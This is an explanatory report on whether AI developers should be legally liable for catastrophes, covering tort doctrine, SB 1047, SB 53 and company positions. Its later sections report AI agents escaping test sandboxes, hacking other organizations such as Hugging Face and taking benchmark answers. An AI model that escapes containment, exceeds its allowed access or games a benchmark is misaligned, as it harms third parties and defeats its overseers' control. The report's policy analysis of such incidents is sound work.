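# What AI companies have said about developer liability for catastrophic harm

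## What it means to hold an AI developer liable for a catastrophe

Developer liability for catastrophic harm means that an AI model's developer is legally required to pay for the harm if the model helps cause mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the businesses that build products on it or the people who use it. Bills on the subject usually set a threshold for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all commented publicly on parts of the question, mostly in response to a bill or a government consultation.

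In the United States, the existing law on liability for harm is tort law, the rules under which injured people sue those who wronged them. Most of it is state law, and judges built most of it case by case. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

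### How a victim recovers damages

The standard example of negligence is a driver who looks at a phone and hits someone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, the victim must ordinarily prove four things: the driver owed other people a duty of care, the driver breached that duty, the victim suffered an injury that courts recognize, and the breach caused the injury.

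A claim fails if even one element is not proved. According to a 2024 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, developers already have a duty to take reasonable care toward everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk. Judges can still narrow a duty when they think a whole category of lawsuits would do more harm than good. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driver's licenses, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

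To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. In practice, a defendant is usually liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated. Courts readily compensate bodily harm and property damage, but they are more reluctant to compensate a business that has only lost revenue.

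A victim who wins a lawsuit receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the losses the injury caused. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages.

### When a crime comes between the model and the harm

In a catastrophe involving AI, a criminal may well have used the AI to cause the harm. The criminal is liable but may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay, so victims seek compensation from the company whose product helped. The company's natural defense is that the crime broke the chain of causation, making it what lawyers call a superseding cause.

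The defense that someone else caused the harm works less often than one might expect. Under New Jersey Courts' *Charge 6.14*, a model jury instruction, a careless defendant remains liable for what third persons did if their acts were reasonably foreseeable. California decisions broadly agree, though some set a higher bar for liability. The notes in Justia's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense*, a California jury instruction, include one formula under which a crime cuts off liability unless it involved "a particular and foreseeable hazard" to a foreseeable class of victims. A developer might foresee that someone would misuse its model for hacking but still dispute that it foresaw the particular hazard to the people who were harmed.

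The American Law Institute's restatements, which are influential summaries of the common law, give a more precise test. Under the second restatement, as a textbook on Open Casebook explains, a defendant remains liable for harm from someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The third restatement drops the phrase "superseding cause" but reaches much the same results. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) examines its section 34, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock after a string of burglaries cannot escape liability by blaming the next burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made ignoring the lock negligent.

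Courts are already hearing such arguments about chatbots. In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Dupré (2026) reported 30 new suits over the company's alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer would make the same arguments about foreseeability and duty after a catastrophe.

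### Recklessness and strict liability

A company is negligent if it fails to notice or deal with a danger that a reasonable company would have dealt with. Recklessness is worse, because the company knows of a serious danger and goes ahead anyway. If an engineer forgets to run a test, that is probably negligence. If the engineer warned the chief executive that the model could probably cripple a power station, and the chief executive still released it, a jury could find recklessness. The distinction affects punitive damages and matters for SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would shield some developers from liability.

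Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for any injuries the animal causes, whatever precautions the owner took. Victims still have to show that the tiger caused the harm.

Under current law, courts probably would not hold the developer of a frontier model strictly liable on the ground that its work is abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan finds that courts have generally applied that form of strict liability to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. Products liability also makes the seller of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A model bill from the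 Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else had substantially altered the model.

### A $2 billion attack on a power grid

Suppose attackers use a developer's model to find and exploit flaws in the software that controls a regional power grid. The attack burns out transformers, wrecks factory machinery, and injures some people. The damage comes to $2 billion. The developer had published a safety plan describing how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks (SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, called this a "safety and security protocol"). The plan included a test of whether the model could help attack infrastructure, but the developer skipped that test to meet a launch date. The police never find the attackers, and the developer can pay any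 judgment.

| Rule | Developer pays | Government pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, victims prove their case | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, victims fail to prove it | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |
| Strict liability that covers misuse | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $500 million cap with a full government backstop | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $0 |

In a negligence suit, the victims' case would center on the skipped test, but that alone would not win it. Although a developer's departure from its own written plan is good evidence of carelessness, jurors would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have run the test. The developer's lawyers would probably concentrate on causation. The victims would lose if the jury found that the test would not have revealed the danger, that the developer would have released the model unfixed even if it had, or that the attackers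 could have managed just as well with a rival's model.

Liability also depends on what the skipped test was for. If the developer had instead skipped a test of whether its model would help with biological weapons, the blackout's victims would probably recover nothing under section 34. The developer would still have been careless, and its model would still have contributed to a disaster, but a blackout is not among the risks that made skipping that test careless.

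In the table, the victims can collect the entire $2 billion award from one defendant. Suppose instead that the jury assigns half the fault to the attackers, 30 percent to the developer and 20 percent to a grid operator that had neglected its security. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the developer owes $600 million and the operator $400 million, and the attackers' $1 billion goes unpaid. Under joint and several liability, victims may collect the whole sum from any wrongdoer able to pay, so the developer could owe all $2 billion. The Future of Life Institute's bill would authorize joint and several liability among the businesses in a model's supply chain.

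In a real blackout, much of the loss would fall on shops and offices that closed for a week without suffering any physical damage. If these lost sales made up $600 million of the $2 billion, the victims might recover only the other $1.4 billion, even with a strong case on every other point.

Under strict liability, the developer would owe the same $2 billion even if it had run every test in its plan, as long as the rule covered misuse by criminals and the victims showed that the model helped cause the damage. This appeals to victims because they wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless to skip the test.

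Strict liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that must choose between two ways of releasing a model. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster bankrupts the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it one, because a company that can show it took reasonable care might escape liability and survive. The argument depends on juries recognizing good precautions, and it is weak in the grid example, where the developer can pay for the damage.

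The last row of the table shows a cap and backstop, which limits what the company must pay and has the government cover some or all of the loss above that limit. A law could include either part without the other. With a cap and no backstop, the victims would bear the remaining $1.5 billion, while adding a backstop limited to $1 billion would reduce their share to $500 million. A cap also doesn't determine what victims have to prove. A legislature could combine it with strict liability, so that victims could recover up to $500 million from the company without proving that it was negligent to skip the test, or with negligence, so that they would have to prove this to recover even the capped amount.

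Fines differ from damages in who receives the money and how soon it can be sought. If state law allowed a $1 million penalty for departing from a published safety plan, the developer would pay the state, not the victims of the grid failure. Punitive damages also punish the developer, but they ordinarily go to the person who sued. A state with power to act before any harm occurs could seek the $1 million, or a court order to run the test, the day after the developer skipped it. The victims could not sue for damages then, because nobody would have been harmed yet.

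### The nuclear precedent

The standard model of a cap and backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025), plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, every reactor in the pool owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million each. The pool has 95 reactors, so this second layer provides up to about $15 billion. With the private insurance and a possible 5 percent surcharge, the total is more than $16 billion. The insurance can cover accidents caused by crimes such as theft or sabotage. Above the limit, Congress must decide whether to provide more relief, and the act identifies no source of funds for it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The largest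 test so far, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and litigation. The act now runs to the end of 2065.

Under this system, the government would pay nothing toward the $2 billion loss. Insurance would cover the first $500 million, and the other $1.5 billion would come to roughly $16 million per reactor. In the invented AI scheme, by contrast, taxpayers start paying as soon as one company has paid its $500 million. An AI version could copy the shared layer, but far fewer companies would share it. Five developers splitting $1.5 billion would owe $300 million each.

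Some scholars nonetheless think the nuclear model can be adapted. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws lessons from it for AI losses that are catastrophic but insurable, and treats strictly uninsurable risks as a separate problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) favors developer liability that is strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, the developer's liability would be capped, and no one else would be liable.

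### How companies state their positions

The companies' views on these rules come from letters to legislators, testimony at hearings, responses to government consultations and statements by spokespeople. A formal letter on a bill deserves the most weight because it is dated, usually signed, and addresses particular clauses, and a company that later reverses itself has to explain why. Consultation responses are also formal, but they tend to answer an agency's broad questions, so they may give little indication of how a company would react to specific wording. At hearings, legislators can press a witness to go beyond a prepared text, though an answer given on the spot may be less precise than the company's settled view. A spokesperson's remark is often a sentence or two that a reporter selected from a longer reply. It can show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, but it seldom shows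 which liability rule the company would accept instead.

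## Anthropic's case for liability after harm

Anthropic made its case for liability in 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. In mid-2024 the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it defined a catastrophe as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan that included enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The plan would have had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would also have had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written.

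The bill would have let California seek large penalties in court from a developer that broke these rules, even if its model had hurt nobody. A court could also have ordered the developer to delete the model. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped define the standards. The state could have sued the developer in the power grid example for skipping its test. It could also have sued a developer that ran every test in its plan, by arguing that the plan was too weak. Anthropic accepted lawsuits over skipped tests but wanted to rule out lawsuits over weak plans.

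### What Anthropic proposed in July 2024

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators adopted all of its amendments. The most important amendment would have replaced most pre-harm enforcement with what Anthropic called deterrence. The state would hold companies responsible for the catastrophes they cause instead of judging how they try to prevent them.

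Developers would still have to publish a safety plan, but each company would choose what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a company that had no plan, failed to carry out its plan, or made materially false statements about it. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care." A company whose plan had a defect connected to the catastrophe would be more likely to lose in court, even if a criminal had used the model to cause the harm.

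Anthropic kept one further exception, which let the state act early against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety." The state would not have to wait for deaths if a developer were about to release a model that plainly helped people make biological weapons. But the letter doesn't define "imminent," and Anthropic also proposed abolishing the Frontier Model Division, the agency best placed to notice such a danger. Anthropic would also have limited the bill's whistleblower protections to reports of false statements or breaches of the safety plan. An engineer who believed a model was dangerous even though the company had followed its plan would have had to rely on California's existing whistleblower law.

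Anthropic wrote in its summary that a developer "should also share liability" if a substandard plan materially contributed to a catastrophe. In its list of specific amendments, however, the plan's quality is only "a factor" in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. The amendment, which is the version legislators would have enacted, is a negligence rule. Jurors would also consider the plan's quality, but the victims' burden of proof would stay the same.

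### The premises

The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

1. Companies do not have enough incentive of their own to prevent catastrophes.
2. Nobody yet knows which safety measures work, so detailed rules would probably require some of the wrong ones.
3. Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
4. The prospect of liability will make developers use that knowledge to prevent catastrophes.

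Anthropic also compared AI models with laptops to explain why a developer should answer for a crime that someone else commits. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly refuse to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. But a developer can in principle train a model not to take part in destruction. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models by others and to take reasonable measures to prevent them.

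Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held the underlying view two years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

The laptop comparison is a good reason to treat developers differently from laptop makers, but being able to prevent a harm does not always create a legal duty to do so, as car dealers and driver's licenses show. The case for a duty is stronger with AI because the possible harm is much greater. Safeguards can still fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic has told investors that people might circumvent its safeguards. The proposed duty is only to take reasonable measures, so a failed safeguard would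 not by itself make the developer liable.

Most people who worry about catastrophic risk would agree that companies' own incentives are too weak, and Anthropic has since supplied evidence of this. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also told investors that delaying a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position. The company therefore bears much of the burden of caution, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

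Anthropic based its claim that nobody knows what works on its own experience. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei added that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95 percent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

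This ignorance is a problem for courts as well as regulators. Jurors cannot easily decide whether a plan fell short of best practices if there are no best practices yet. Anthropic expected published plans to create a standard over time, as companies learned from experience and from one another. That could work if several companies published strong plans, but if they all published weak ones, a weak plan would look normal. Jurors would have the advantage over a regulator of knowing how the catastrophe happened, but they would still have to judge the developer by what it could reasonably have known beforehand.

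Developers probably knew more than California's government about frontier models in 2024. Critics of the letter replied that this was a reason to build the government's expertise, and Anthropic was asking legislators to eliminate the agency that would have acquired it. One critic pointed out that a new regulator might take two or three years to set up, so if dangerous models were only a few years away, the state had to start before best practices had settled.

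### Whether liability would deter a careless developer

Liability deters carelessness only if the company expects carelessness to be expensive. The expected cost is roughly the chance of disaster, as the company sees it, times the chance that victims would win in court, times the damages or what the company can pay, whichever is smaller. The table below assumes that a careless release really has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.

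| Situation | Expected harm | Cost the developer expects |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion disaster, victims certain to win | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion disaster, victims have even odds of winning | $20 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion disaster, victims certain to win, but the developer puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $20,000 |
| $400 billion disaster, victims certain to win, but the developer has only $5 billion | $4 billion | $50 million |

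In the first row, liability works as Anthropic hoped. The developer expects to pay for all the harm it risks, so it has good reason to spend up to $20 million to prevent the disaster.

The second row shows the effect of uncertain proof, such as the doubts about causation in the grid example. Anthropic's amendment would have helped victims show that the developer was careless, because they could point to a poor plan. It would have done much less to help them prove causation.

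The third row covers a developer that doubts the risk. Anthropic presented its approach as attractive to honest skeptics, who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril." But if the skeptics are wrong, the people living near the power station suffer too. A company that thinks a disaster is almost impossible will spend almost nothing to avoid liability for it. A mandatory test would apply to that company whatever it believed. This is a serious weakness in Anthropic's approach, because the companies that most need an incentive may be the ones that take the risk least seriously.

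The figures in the last row come from a critic of the letter. A developer with $5 billion could pay for a $1 billion disaster, so liability would give it a proper reason to prevent one. After a $400 billion disaster, the victims would recover little more than 1 percent of their losses. The critic thought a series of smaller disasters might teach companies to be careful in time, but liability would be inadequate if the first disaster were enormous. The critic proposed penalizing dangerous practices before they cause harm, as regulators do with nuclear plants. Another critic preferred compulsory insurance for a very large sum.

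Some harm is also irreversible. Damages can support the families of the dead, but they cannot undo a pandemic, and after human extinction nobody would be alive to sue. Anthropic wanted companies to be free to "iterate and learn," which is a sensible way to improve a safety plan if the mistakes are survivable. Anthropic's only real answer to unsurvivable mistakes was the exception for imminent risks, which would help only if the state noticed the danger in time.

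### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, has the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), which was smaller than the loss in the grid example.

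These warnings show that Anthropic takes the problem of unpayable damages seriously enough to disclose it. They are not forecasts, since companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in an S-1.

Anthropic is also much richer than the company in the critic's example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its funds on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay for the $2 billion grid attack about 65 times. A $400 billion disaster would still leave $269 billion unpaid. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so if it went bankrupt, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever was left.

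### The August letter, the veto and SB 53

The Appropriations Committee adopted many of Anthropic's amendments in August 2024. It eliminated the Frontier Model Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement, though the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm. In an August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, which Amodei signed, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Other large developers, including OpenAI, opposed it.

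Anthropic counted liability among the amended bill's benefits. It approved of how the bill made clear that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and tied their liability to the quality of their safety plans. It also said that requiring only transparency would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

Anthropic wanted "harder incentives" and named three that might work: stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a reason to prevent catastrophes, and regulation of insurance. It did not choose among them. The insurance option now looks more difficult than it did in 2024, given what the company has told investors about insurers' capacity. Insurers can reward safe developers with lower premiums only for losses they are willing to cover.

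Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The following year Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks but does not set standards for the plan's contents, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about their risks. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

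SB 53 dropped SB 1047's provisions on catastrophe liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 34 provisions in SB 53, none of which concerns damages for victims. People harmed in a catastrophe would have to rely on ordinary tort law, although they could use a developer's published plan as evidence.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, praising its disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The announcement mentioned monetary penalties but not liability to victims. SB 53 is close to what the company had called inadequate a year earlier, a transparency law backed by only a small financial penalty. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. Amodei later conceded that measures such as transparency laws were "not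 enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible.

### Anthropic's 2026 proposals

By June 2026, Amodei was going much further, calling in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane.

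In July 2024 Anthropic opposed letting the state penalize a developer for inadequate safety measures before any harm occurred. Amodei defends the change in position by arguing that the risks were too unclear then for good rules but no longer are. He pointed above all to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier models threaten cybersecurity. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years" and cited aerospace and automobiles as industries where such rules work. Amodei's proposal, made 22 months later, fits that timeline and uses the same comparison.

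The reasons given in 2024 and 2026 match less well. In 2024 Anthropic was waiting for best practices to become better established, whereas in 2026 Amodei argued mainly that the dangers had arrived. In the framework it published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that frontier AI evaluation was still a young discipline and that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist. The company therefore seems to have come to think that waiting was riskier than making rules under uncertainty, as its critics had argued in 2024.

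As in the earlier approach, developers would write their own safety plans under the framework, but an independent evaluator would assess the risks. Anthropic's enforcement options include letting an agency seek fines or a ban on new releases if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. Penalties for skipping required evaluations would grow with a company's global revenue, making them harder to ignore than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

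The framework protects existing liability law without strengthening it. Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal safety law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law, and that Congress should leave state common-law claims in place. This is consistent with the company's opposition to SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would shield some developers from liability. But the framework's obligations for developers neither give victims a new right to sue nor revive the 2024 clause that tied reasonable care to the quality of a safety plan. The required risk reports and outside evaluations might help victims by giving them better evidence of what a developer knew.

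A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, proposed much narrower government powers than Amodei had described in June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. This is close to the exception for imminent risks in the July 2024 letter.

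In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized the draft for its lack of standards for evaluators, its high bar for blocking a model, and its preemption of state laws on frontier AI. All three complaints concern regulation before harm, not compensation afterward. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argued that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

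## The argument that developers should not answer for others' misuse

Anthropic told California's legislators that developers should take reasonable care to stop other people from using their models to cause a catastrophe. Google has argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse at all. Meta opposed SB 1047 partly because of the requirements the bill would have imposed on companies that publish their models.

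### What Google, Meta and Microsoft have said

The fullest statement comes from Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which the company submitted when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should bear the responsibility, and any liability, for that step. It said a model's developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over what deployers, the businesses that put the model into products, do with it. Google concluded, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Under its proposal, developers would instead give deployers information, such as documentation of how they trained the model.

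Google was discussing legal obligations for "high-risk AI systems" in general, in a part of the submission about the rules America should promote abroad, and it made no exception for catastrophes. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* concluded that Google did not want to be responsible if someone used a future version of Gemini, its main model, to create a new pathogen. Google's sentence is broad enough to support that reading, but the pathogen example came from the journalist. Google also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025) reported that Google had opposed laws like SB 1047.

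In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, sent Senator Wiener a letter about SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman objected that the bill required developers to meet "standards that don't exist" and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers." GovTech treated the letter as the clearest example of companies' resistance to liability for downstream uses. Neither objection settles who should pay if someone outside the company alters a Meta model and uses it to kill hundreds of people.

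Microsoft's best-known proposals would regulate AI before it causes harm. In its 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, the company, like Google, proposed dividing legal duties by role, with separate ones for businesses that build applications, those that develop powerful models and those that run data centers. It also favored licenses for developers of the most capable models, and its president, Brad Smith, backed licensing again before a Senate subcommittee that September. But a license to build or release a model doesn't settle who compensates victims, so these proposals leave open whether a developer should pay when others misuse its model to cause a catastrophe.

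In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models," according to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026).

### The premises behind the argument

Google's submission supplies most of the argument, and opponents of SB 1047 supplied the rest:

1. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee or see most of what people do with it.
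2. Whoever controls a use should bear responsibility for it.
3. If developers had to pay for misuse, they would withhold models or stop publishing the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model.

An industry coalition letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) compared SB 1047 to a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody could misuse their engines and held them automatically liable for any harm. The analogy has the same weakness as the laptop comparison, because nobody can train an engine to refuse. The letter also exaggerated the bill, which by then required reasonable care from developers rather than a guarantee. Wiener (2024) had written in May that he had rejected both automatic liability for damage and a right for any member of the public to sue.

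The second premise, about control, cannot justify the exemption alone, because a developer controls how it trains and tests a model, what safeguards it adds and whether it releases the model. In the power grid example, the developer alone decided to skip the test. The developer would be responsible for that failure under Google's principle of control, but Google's sentence about misuse would excuse it because criminals carried out the attack.

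Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, proposed a better version of the principle, that responsibility should be proportionate to each party's ability to cause or mitigate harm. This allows several parties to share it. In the grid example, the jury assigned 30 percent of the fault to the developer, which therefore owed $600 million. Under Google's rule, the developer would owe nothing, and the victims would bear that loss unless the court shifted it to the grid operator.

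### A model on the developer's own servers

Users of a hosted model don't get a copy of it. They send requests to servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close an attacker's account. Developers sometimes learn of serious misuse. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to compromise American government systems.

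Google's point about visibility is stronger when a deployer stands between the developer and the user. Suppose a security company builds a product on a developer's model to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks. The security company can check that each client owns the network being tested, but the developer may see only technical requests that would look the same if they came from a criminal. The developer could reasonably leave checking clients to the security company, but it would still be better placed to change what the model refuses to do.

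A law that exempts developers from liability for third parties' conduct would be hard to apply to hosted models. Tran gives the example of SB 243, a California law that requires companies running companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. A company without a protocol has broken the law whatever its users do. But if a state required developers to keep monitoring how people use their models, a developer could argue that the state was penalizing it for its users' behavior. Monitoring is one of the best defenses against misuse of a hosted model, so an exemption meant for developers who cannot see misuse might also protect developers who choose not to monitor for it.

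### An open-weight model that a stranger alters

If the developer instead publishes the weights, a stranger can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model further on data about biological weapons, much as in an example from CCIA. The developer cannot see this happening, refuse the stranger's requests or recall the model. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, startups also argued, in response to SB 1047, that a company has little control over what happens after someone else downloads its model.

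The developer did control the decision to publish. Before publishing, it could have tested how easily someone could remove the safeguards and what the model would do without them. The developer cannot undo publication, so it's fair to expect particular care at that stage. The strength of the case against the developer also depends on what the stranger added. The developer contributed little if the dangerous knowledge came from the stranger's data, but much more if the model already had that knowledge and the stranger only stopped it from refusing.

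The third premise is most convincing for open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that critics of SB 1047 feared liability would discourage companies like Meta from publishing weights, which would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own models. A developer that sells access to a model can raise its prices to cover an expected $20 million in misuse costs, but one that gives the weights away has no customers to charge, even though startups and researchers receive much of the benefit. It might therefore withhold a model that would do the public more good than harm.

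Liability would also discourage releases that do more harm than good, which is one of its purposes. Kahn reported that in October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. Altman has a commercial interest, since OpenAI competes with those models, but his warning makes it harder to call such attacks unforeseeable. A negligence rule seems a reasonable compromise, since it would give a defense to developers that had tested carefully for tampering but not to those that published without checking.

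### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to test the model without internet access, but the model reportedly escaped by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw, according to a letter from House members Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026). LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that about 1,000 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Porcaro counted at least four breaches in all. The agents reportedly took only the answers to a benchmark, so the known damage was slight.

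The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it is a useful test of the argument because no customer had requested the attack and no outsider had altered the model. OpenAI ran the agents and controlled the test, so under Google's principle, OpenAI would be responsible for that step.

OpenAI could still deny negligence, perhaps by arguing that nobody knew about the flaw. That would be a weak defense under section 34 of the restatement. Testing a model that can hack carries an obvious risk that it will hack someone, and the harm would be within that risk even if nobody could have predicted how the model would do it. The victims would still have to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

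Other developers have the same problem. Casar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's models had left their test environments and hacked other organizations in three incidents, which Anthropic failed to detect for months. A similar case could easily arise outside a laboratory, for example if a customer gives an agent an innocent task and the agent attacks another company along the way. That case would involve a downstream user but no misuse, so Google's sentence about misuse would not decide who should pay.

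### Whether testing makes misuse foreseeable

The claim that developers cannot foresee misuse is hard to reconcile with their own testing. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all voluntarily committed to testing their models for safety, according to Senator Wiener's office. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission lists threat modeling and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, among the company's ways of identifying risks. The part of Google's submission that denied responsibility for users' misuse also urged the government to evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity threats.

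A developer can foresee that someone might use its model for a biological attack without foreseeing every use of the model or knowing who the attacker will be. Executives' public warnings make the victims' case easier to prove and could also support punitive damages. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) imagined a plaintiff's lawyer reading Altman's and Amodei's warnings to a jury, and wrote that no industry had ever documented its own foreseeable risks so loudly.

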